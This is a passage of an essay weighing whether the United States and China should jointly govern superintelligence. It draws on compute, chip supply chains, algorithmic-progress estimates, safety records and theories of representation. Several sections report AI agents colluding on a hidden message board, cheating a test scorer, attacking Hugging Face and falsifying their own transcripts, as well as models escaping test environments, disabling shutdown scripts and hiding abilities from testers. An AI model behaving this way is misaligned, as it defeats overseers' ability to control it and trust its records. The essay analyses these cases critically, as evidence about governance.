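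The gap between the two leaders is much smaller in models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong. "Notable" is a looser term than "frontier", since a model can qualify by being widely cited. The best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*. Chinese companies achieved this with much less private investment in AI, which came to $12.4 billion in China in 2025 and $285.9 billion in the United States (The Next Web, 2026). These figures leave out state funding.

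So the United States leads alone in compute and investment, but shares the lead in models with China. Hardware alone would support American custody, and would give China a weaker claim than the other countries combined. China's place depends on how much its companies achieve with few chips, which American officials say is partly the result of training on the outputs of American models. This is a problem for the argument, because if China can stay near the frontier with a seventh of the American compute, other countries may be able to follow with less.

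The United States and China may well be the only countries that could build superintelligence soon, but they would begin to lose that position if they used it to stop development. The MIRI estimates give some idea of how long it would last: about six months for an American pause, and perhaps a couple of years for a joint pause without global enforcement. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence.

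### Who controls the supply of chips

Stopping everyone else depends on controlling chips, and neither country can make advanced AI chips without help. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of them, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the leading ones. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to make the smallest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

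China is trying to build its own version of this chain, but most of the critical chipmaking machines it imports still come from the Netherlands and Japan, as KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The United States is less exposed, but it also relies on other countries, including China, which has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to Ruberry (2026) in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*.

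In a post on how to deal with states that refuse to join its draft agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team lists Taiwan and the Netherlands among the necessary "key players". The team argues that outsiders would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if the coalition included China, the United States "and their close allies". Those allies include the states where TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers operate. If the Dutch government let ASML sell to anyone, outsiders could buy its chipmaking machines despite a ban run from Washington and Beijing.

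The United States might be able to force the Dutch to cooperate by threatening to cut ASML off from American parts and customers. That would show its power over the Netherlands, but also that it needs Dutch help. No halt can work without the United States and China, but it probably can't work without several other states either. If being indispensable earned a seat on the Executive Council, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would have seats too.

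Governments can also gain less than it appears from having part of the industry on their soil. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 positions that a country can occupy. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine of them, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has four positions on its territory and one linked to its companies. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control.

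### Private owners and published models

Companies hold most of the capability that the argument credits to the two governments. Industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI. Stanford HAI estimates that the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. American private investment in AI was fourteen times that amount in 2025 alone.

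Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, argues that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, and that whether companies or the state should govern AI remains unsettled. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while its Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. Segal thinks the answer is clearer in China, where the Communist Party sets the strategy and directs companies to pursue it.

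One could reply that legal power over the companies is what matters, and both governments have plenty of that. American export controls already determine much of where the world's chips go. I think this is right, but other governments have the same kind of power. The Dutch government can regulate ASML, and Taiwan's can regulate TSMC.

Some of the capability is outside any government's control because its developers have published it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's numerical weights, run the model on their own computers and train it further. Once thousands of people have copies, a government can't recall them. Models with unrestricted open weights were the second most common type of notable release in 2025, after models available only through the developer's servers. Small developers can also come close to matching large ones. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the non-profit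 Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly ninety times fewer parameters, mainly because its developers selected their training data more carefully.

Downloading a model does not give a country the means to build a better one, and running many copies still takes a lot of chips. Open weights therefore narrow the gap between a third state and the frontier without closing it.

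### How long hardware keeps others out

A lead in compute keeps other states from matching today's frontier only for a time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability every year. Suppose that a third state can train models with one hundredth of the leaders' compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the state can match today's frontier after *t* years, where *r*^*t* = 100, or *t* = ln 100 / ln *r*.

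The answer depends heavily on *r*. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, covering 2012 to 2023, puts the yearly fall at about threefold. At that rate, the state would need 4.2 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, which cuts the wait to 2.6 years.

They reached this figure by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* according to *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *k* measures how much capability rises with compute and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed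 capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the three families gave very different values of *k*, and estimates of the yearly factor range from 1 to 50. The third state never catches up if the factor is 1, but does so in fourteen months if it is 50.

Other analysts think catching up is even faster. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a rate of 16× to 60× per year from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the post objected that this result depends on two or three models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for poor algorithms. The objection seems fair to me, so I would treat these figures as an upper range.

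The state may also buy more chips while it waits. The total compute of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The last column of the table assumes that the state's training compute grows at the same rate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the estimate | Years to match today's frontier, compute fixed | Years if its compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
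|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho's 2024 paper | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 16-fold | MIRI Technical Governance Team, low | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 60-fold | MIRI Technical Governance Team, high | 1.1 | 0.9 |

A state that reaches today's frontier will have caught up with the leaders only if they have stopped training, so the calculation matters most for a ban.

Under a ban, though, these figures are probably too short. They rest on the assumption that the third state gets new algorithms as fast as the world finds them, but the ban would stop the laboratories that find most of them. Some algorithms also help little at small scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient.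 The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that progress in non-member states could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but thinks this would take a state with few chips many years.

New evidence from Anthropic makes compute harder to rely on as grounds for custody. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stated on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically assumed that it used more.

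Many countries could acquire that much compute. In the MIRI example, sixteen H100s could perform 10^23 operations in about ten weeks, so performing 10^26 in the same time would take about 16,000 H100s, costing around $500 million. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If third states have about 18% of that, their roughly three million would in principle be enough for nearly two hundred such runs at once.

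Most of those chips are already used for other work, and American companies own many of them. Kaplan's statement also covers most Claude models, not all, so the strongest may have needed more compute. A final training run comes after many experiments, so a government that bought 16,000 chips would not have a frontier model within a few months. The need for experiments is one reason Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research.

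However, it would mostly lack knowledge, which the two countries control less tightly than chips. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head. Methods can leak, and researchers can emigrate. A hardware-based claim to custody therefore weakens as algorithms improve, and custodians would have to police research as well as data centres, as the MIRI draft already proposes. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a related point about regulation, saying that rules should take account of what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, because a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some capable models.

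### What the two countries would have a duty to do

If the United States and China were the only countries able to prevent a catastrophe, most people would agree that they ought to prevent it, at least if they could do so without too great a sacrifice. Similarly, the only person on a beach who can swim ought to rescue a drowning child. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already impose strict safety measures against risks, such as nuclear accidents, that are hundreds of times less likely than extinction would be at a 10% chance and would kill millions of times fewer people.

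But since the two countries could not do it alone, the duty would also fall on the others whose help they need. For instance, the Dutch government would have a duty to control ASML's exports. It could do this under its own laws, in cooperation with the two powers, without taking orders from them.

Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so a large part of their duty to prevent the catastrophe is to restrain their own companies. They can do this without anyone else's obedience. MIRI estimates that this alone would gain some time.

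On this view, the two countries are more like the polluting factory than the swimmer. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 and required controls on the smelter and compensation for any further damage. Canada had a duty because it could stop the fumes, but it gained no right to license smelters in Washington State.

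Under the United Nations climate convention of 1992, developed countries agreed to take the lead against climate change because they had produced most of the past emissions and had more money and technology. They took on heavier duties than other states, but did not gain the right to approve other countries' power stations.

Restraint by the two leading countries gives others a chance to overtake them, whereas smoke from one smelter does not make other smelters more dangerous. A defender of joint custody could rightly object that self-restraint may therefore not be enough, but this doesn't show that the two countries should decide what everyone else must do.

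### Whether the duty brings authority

The common claim that anyone with a duty is entitled to the means to carry it out is much less plausible when the means belong to someone else. Parents must feed their children, but this gives them no authority over the grocer. A doctor with the only effective treatment must offer it, but may not force it on a competent adult who refuses.

The refusing patient mainly risks his own life, while a state that builds superintelligence risks everyone's. Quarantine is a closer comparison. Public health officers may detain a traveller who carries a dangerous infection, even if the traveller objects. But they have this power because a law gives it to them, usually with a right of appeal. An epidemiologist who understands the disease far better than they do still can't detain anyone. Knowledge and equipment are good reasons to appoint someone to such an office,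 but they don't give anyone its powers without an appointment.

Either the United States or China could wreck any halt by refusing to take part, so negotiators have to offer them terms they will accept. Scher and colleagues write that the two countries' strategic interests "must be accommodated". The power to block an agreement gives the two countries a say in what it contains, including a veto over what it demands of them, but it does not give them the right to set the terms for other countries, such as Brazil. Similarly, when a jury must be unanimous, a single juror can prevent a conviction but cannot convict anyone alone.

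Permission to defend oneself does not amount to authority either. If a state is about to release something that could kill its neighbours, they may be entitled to stop it by force, and the MIRI draft invokes this right for its Protective Actions. But self-defence could at most justify stopping a particular dangerous project. A person who may knock a gun out of an attacker's hand does not gain the right to decide which neighbours may own tools. The Executive Council would also approve modest training runs, cap chip production and amend the rules, which would require a right to be obeyed.

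### The argument from urgency

Defenders of joint custody could grant all of this and reply that there is no time to appoint anyone. The United Nations Security Council can't enforce a halt against the United States or China, because each has a veto. A coalition of middle powers could not make American or Chinese laboratories stop. But the two powers together probably could stop nearly everyone else, since most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from one or both of them, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team notes. Delay also makes a halt harder to enforce, because chips spread, bottlenecks in the supply chain loosen, and AI may begin to speed up AI research. If nobody else can enforce a halt and waiting could be fatal, insisting on a proper procedure might mean no halt ever happens.

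The best argument for joint custody on grounds of capability relies on the fact that people sometimes acquire authority in an emergency without anyone appointing them. When a doctor happens to be at the scene of a road accident, the bystanders have good reason to do as she says, even if one of her instructions seems odd, because someone could die while they argue. Her authority comes close to a right to rule, and it rests on little more than her being there and knowing what to do.

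Her authority, however, covers only the accident and ends when the ambulance arrives. By analogy, urgency could support a ban on building superintelligence, and perhaps inspections to enforce the ban. It could not support a shared project to build superintelligence, because deciding to go ahead is not an emergency measure. Nor could it support two national projects that kept rivals out. Urgency is also a poor justification for an arrangement that might last for decades, as the one in the MIRI draft might, because the two powers would have ample time to ask other states for their consent.

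There may be time to ask other states for their consent even at the start. If a joint pause would hold for a couple of years without controls on anyone else, Washington and Beijing could pause first and use that time to negotiate. Two years is short for a treaty of this size, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the real figure could be lower. Faster algorithms therefore make a halt more urgent. But they also make it less realistic for the two powers to impose one without consent, because inspectors can hardly find and monitor every group of 16,000 chips, let alone smaller groups, without help from the host governments.

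A claim to emergency authority is also weaker when the person making it is still causing the emergency. Bystanders would have little reason to take orders from a driver who was still running people over. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China had ordered its companies to stop training more powerful models.

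## The two countries' records of managing risk

People often decide whom to trust with something dangerous by looking at how they handled the last dangerous thing. A defender of joint custody could reason the same way about the two AI powers:

1. The United States and China have managed the risks of today's AI well.
2. A power that has managed one dangerous technology well can be trusted with the next.
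3. A power that can be trusted with a technology has the right to control it on everyone's behalf.
4. So the United States and China have the right to control superintelligence.

Loke complained that a great power's influence doesn't explain why it would act responsibly. Past conduct might explain it, so on this point the argument from past conduct is stronger than the argument from capability. A reasonable list of good conduct would include binding rules, open disclosure of incidents, inspection by people the inspected party does not control, and evidence that safeguards have prevented harm. Since companies build the models, a government deserves credit only for conduct it required or at least encouraged.

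### Rules in force

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States. The Beijing lawyer Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and provisions on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that deal with AI took effect in January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. A regulation on AI companions followed in July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that the final text is softer than the draft but protects children more strictly.

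Most of these rules protect users, data and political order. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) finds that Chinese developers usually worry less about a future capability threshold than about breaking rules on politically sensitive content. SCSP is an American think tank that wants the United States to win the technology race, but *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) similarly argues that some of what the Chinese state means by AI safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so the Chinese government may count a rule that stops a chatbot from discussing a party leader as AI safety, even though the rule does nothing to keep a superintelligence under control.

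Chinese regulators take loss of control seriously on paper. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written by the national standards committee TC260 under the guidance of China's internet regulator, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments into real systems, and it warns that AI may be starting to improve itself. It also calls innovation the first priority and lists other countries' export controls among the risks to AI safety.

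However, the framework isn't law. A Chinese legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) calls it a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the previous edition might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Chinese regulators have since become more specific about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that, under joint guidelines issued in May 2026, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents.

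The American government relies mostly on AI companies' promises to manage risk. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor, and give oversight to an independent board committee. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

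The AI pact had no deadlines until December, when the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some with the White House. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An audit against a company's own standards can show that the company follows them, but not that they are adequate.

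Some American states have gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state. This law bears more directly on joint custody than most of China's binding rules do. But it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, which by Kaplan's account leaves out most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The White House has meanwhile proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The framework was still a proposal in July. If it passed, the United States would lose some of the best evidence in its record of managing risk.

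### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known failure to control AI happened in the United States. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days: two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

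Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had set up a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it in five days. An error in the test had made many of the agents' exercises impossible to solve, and these agents looked for a way to cheat instead. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

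The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. People who supervise thousands of agents depend on such records. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

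The agents did this to get a passing score, and it required neither superintelligence nor a wish to harm anyone. The episode gives little reason to think that an American laboratory can keep a much more capable system inside a test environment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee containment even for current agents.

OpenAI's conduct afterwards was better. It twice invited the investigators back to address gaps they had noted in their evidence, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Wijk and colleagues were candid about the limits of their inquiry. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the text notes. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, or a later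 compromise of its internal systems. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also acknowledge that in some judgement calls they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

This inquiry was conducted by invitation, unlike an airliner crash investigation, in which investigators do not need the airline's permission to examine the wreckage and the airline cannot edit their findings. Public authorities became involved later, in November, when California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

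### Disclosure in the two countries

A country whose companies admit to many incidents may look worse than one whose companies admit to none, so a fair comparison has to give credit for disclosure, and American companies deserve some. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation during evaluations, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident, according to Mascellino. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies before the investigation at OpenAI. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation.

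Chinese companies publish much less about safety testing than American ones do. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, and found published safety results for 31, or 3.6%. Only nine had results available at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count is weaker evidence against the companies than it seems, because it goes back to years when few developers anywhere published such tests, and it treats every release alike, however weak the model. Companies may also test in private, as DeepSeek reportedly does, but other governments can't rely on tests they never see.

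The best-known Chinese incident came to light abroad. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. Chinese developers' habit of publishing model weights lets outsiders test a model without its maker's consent. Hugging Face also used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July attack because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. But a model's weights are already public by the time outside testers find anything alarming.

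### Inspection by outsiders

US laboratories have given outside evaluators more access than any Chinese laboratories are known to have given. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements that let four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work inside the company within an agreed scope. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

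China has not proposed embedding independent monitors in its companies, as The Straits Times notes, but Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party assessments. State-affiliated institutes also run tests. Companies register to take part in one set of assessments, described in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A major state-affiliated think tank has published the unwelcome finding that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. AI Safety in China reports that the same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

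American practice is stronger on this point, but mostly because of decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI rather than the federal government. The companies could presumably end the arrangements when the agreements expire. Inspection by invited compatriots is also weak evidence of how either state would treat the foreign inspectors that the MIRI draft requires, and neither government has accepted anything like that for AI.

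### Signs that safeguards prevent harm

Prevention is the hardest item on the list to assess, because harms that did not happen cannot be observed. Ratings of companies and models offer indirect evidence.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade AI developers for its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Two other American companies, xAI and Meta, received a D, as did the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek. Alibaba, also Chinese, received a D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The index depends heavily on what companies publish, so it probably understates the work of Chinese companies that test in private. Because xAI and Meta did about as badly as the Chinese companies, it is hard to credit the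 leading companies' better grades to their government.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a newer measure of model behavior, the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on its task, across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All five models are American, so these figures can't be used to judge which country manages AI better. They do show that a company's name is a poor guide to how a given model behaves. Google's two models are nearly 55 percentage points apart, and OpenAI's model had the lowest rate even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face five months before.

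A low rate of cheating in 25 scenarios is welcome, but it doesn't measure whether a company could contain a model that was trying to escape. The rate may also be higher when many agents work together, as they did in July.

The best independent work on Chinese AI safety comes from Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, publishes a yearly survey of the field and runs its own tests of frontier models. According to headlines in its *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

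Some of that research could become a system for deciding when to stop developing a model. Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, has written a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework under which a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed or deployed further. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul summit's safety commitments, and others later joined a domestic pledge. But SCSP judges that the people in China who work on frontier risk have far less institutional power than the officials responsible for security and industry. The State Council wants more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027, and officials who have to meet that target have little reason to hold back a model because safety researchers say it has crossed a red line.

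### Military use of AI

A state's use of AI in war is evidence of its own judgement rather than a company's. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the American military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November, cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored.

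Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Outsiders therefore cannot yet say whether AI contributed to the deaths. The delay itself counts against the United States, because a steward has to account for its actions, especially when children have died.

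China's record is cleaner partly because it has not fought a comparable war with AI. Its diplomats urge caution, and in September its deputy representative at the United Nations warned against an arms race in military AI. But "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout warfare, has been a formal objective of its armed forces since 2019, and SCSP finds little argument for restraint in their public doctrine.

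The two governments' one shared achievement in managing risk dates from November 2024, when President Joe Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement, and the understanding that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 extends the idea to other major military operations. But the Lima statement has no means of verification, and a human can be involved in a decision without having much control over it. When the American military hit 1,000 targets in 24 hours, it averaged one about every 86 seconds. Several teams may have worked in parallel, or checked the targets days earlier, but a person who approves strikes at anything near that pace can hardly examine each one.

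### From a record to a right

This evidence makes the first premise doubtful. China has rules but little disclosure, while the United States does have disclosure but has few rules. A defender of joint custody could answer that the technology is young, that both countries are improving and that no AI accident has yet caused a catastrophe. Even if that answer is enough, the argument must still show that the two countries' records justify trusting them, and that this trust would give them a right to joint custody.

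A few years without a catastrophe tell us little about how safe a developer's methods are. If one developer's methods carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and another's carry a 5% chance, the first has about a 99.5% chance of getting through five years safely, and the second about 77%. Someone who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be either kind should be only 56% confident after five safe years that it is the safer one. The nuclear powers' record has the same weakness. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a computer's warning of incoming American missiles was false. He was right, but the fact that no war followed is better evidence of his good sense than of sound Soviet procedures.

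Near misses are more informative, since they are more common than catastrophes and show how safeguards fail. A country that discloses its near misses and learns from them arguably becomes more trustworthy. Commercial flying became so safe this way because each crash, however terrible, leaves investigators alive to study it and other aircraft to repair. When OpenAI's agents attacked one company, Hugging Face, people could stop, read the transcripts and change the tests. A superintelligence that escaped might leave nobody able to do so. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

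Experience with today's systems may also not carry over because developers learn how a model behaves mostly by testing it. TC260 already lists models that notice they are being tested and change their behaviour to get a better result. More capable models should be better at this, so a long series of reassuring tests would be weaker evidence about a superintelligence than about a chatbot, even if the same people ran them with equal care.

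Even if a country's record earns trust, that trust does not give it a right to oversee others. An airline with an excellent safety record deserves its passengers' trust, but it has no right to license other airlines or ground their planes. Several parties can also earn such trust at once, and some third states may have earned more of it than the United States and China. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute caught Kimi K3 getting round its controls. If a good record entitled a state to a seat on the Executive Council, Britain would have a respectable claim to one.

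Defenders of joint custody can reasonably reply that Britain has never had to restrain a company like OpenAI, so its lack of failures doesn't show that it manages risk well. Only the United States and China have experience of running frontier systems on a large scale, including when those systems go wrong. A custodian without that experience might write rules that sound careful but don't work.

Any competent body would want that experience, but most of it belongs to engineers in a few companies, and a council of nine states could employ or consult them as easily as a council of two. Staff at the British institute have also become good at finding models' flaws without building models themselves. Not building the models may even help, since a government that is counting on a model for its next war or its economic growth has a reason to overlook its flaws. Joint custody would draw most on experience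 of the two governments managing a dangerous AI system together, and they have none yet. As SCSP notes, neither government agreed at the September summit to slow anything down.

A country's record of managing risk is more useful for disqualifying it as a steward than for appointing it. Bull thought that the superpowers had weakened their claim to a special role by behaving irresponsibly. Other states could likewise refuse to trust a government that hid a serious incident or let its companies ignore their own safety limits. Any steward would then have to keep behaving responsibly, however it got the position.

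## Whether two governments can represent humanity

A steward acts on behalf of other people, so the United States and China would need grounds for saying that they act for everyone. Their size and their differences suggest an argument:

1. Decisions about superintelligence affect everyone on Earth.
2. Whoever represents everyone may take decisions that affect everyone.
3. The United States and China are so large, and so unlike each other, that together they represent everyone.
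4. So the United States and China may take decisions about superintelligence for everyone.

Elected governments use roughly the second premise to justify themselves to citizens who disagree with them. Most of the argument's problems come from the third premise, because "represent" can mean several things.

### Authorised, answerable or similar

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin's 1967 classification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises, distinguishes several forms of representation. A lawyer is authorised to represent a client because the client hired her. Authorisation depends only on how she got the position, so even a bad lawyer has it until the client dismisses her. She is also answerable if the client can demand explanations and replace her. A guardian who looks after a child's savings is neither authorised by the child nor answerable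 to the child, but may still serve the child's interests well. A jury can stand for a town because its members resemble the townspeople. Defenders of joint custody would use both resemblance and service, which Pitkin treats separately, as reasons to expect good decisions from governments that most of the world did not choose.

Nobody outside the two countries has authorised either government to act for them. Other governments could give that authorisation by freely signing a treaty, but it would come from their signatures, not from the size and variety of the two powers.

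The two governments would also be only weakly accountable. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven ways to hold international actors to account. Superiors can remove subordinates, one organisation can supervise another, funders can withhold money, courts can impose penalties, customers and investors can go elsewhere, peers can evaluate one another, and organisations with bad reputations can lose support. The United States and China have no superior or supervisor, and a court could do little to either government without that government's cooperation. They would evaluate each other as peers. Other states could damage their reputations, and a few, such as the Netherlands, could withhold supplies.

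A group can represent people who did not elect it. Charities, for instance, speak for refugees at international meetings. But a charity cannot give refugees orders. The more power self-appointed representatives have over people, the more it matters that those people did not appoint them, and joint custody would give the two governments a great deal of power.

### A fifth of humanity

United Nations population estimates for 2025 and World Bank output figures for 2024, at market exchange rates, give the two countries these approximate shares:

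| | United States | China | Both | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 347 million (4%) | 1.42 billion (17%) | 21% | 79% |
| Seats in the United Nations | 1 of 193 | 1 of 193 | 1% | 99% |
| World output | 26% | 17% | 43% | 57% |

The United States and China are a minority on every count. Adjusting for differences in prices would lower their share of world output to about a third. Either way, output measures economic weight, and few people think that votes should be proportional to income. United Nations seats are allocated by state rather than by population, which raises a separate question about equality between states.

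The United States and China contain a fifth of humanity, but a sample's size does not make it representative. A pollster can learn about a whole country from a thousand people only because she picks them at random. The populations of these two countries are far from a random sample of the world, and they include nobody who lives in a low-income country or in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

Neither the United States government nor the Chinese government represents its own citizens perfectly. Even if both did, nearly 6.5 billion people, about four in five worldwide, would still be unrepresented.

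American voters choose their president in a competitive election and can punish the president's party at the next one. In 2024 Donald Trump won just under half the votes on a turnout of about 64%, or slightly less than a third of eligible voters. His government has not followed majority opinion on AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, while the White House has relied on voluntary promises. ISCA, the Singapore accountancy body, cites a survey in which only 31% of American respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country covered.

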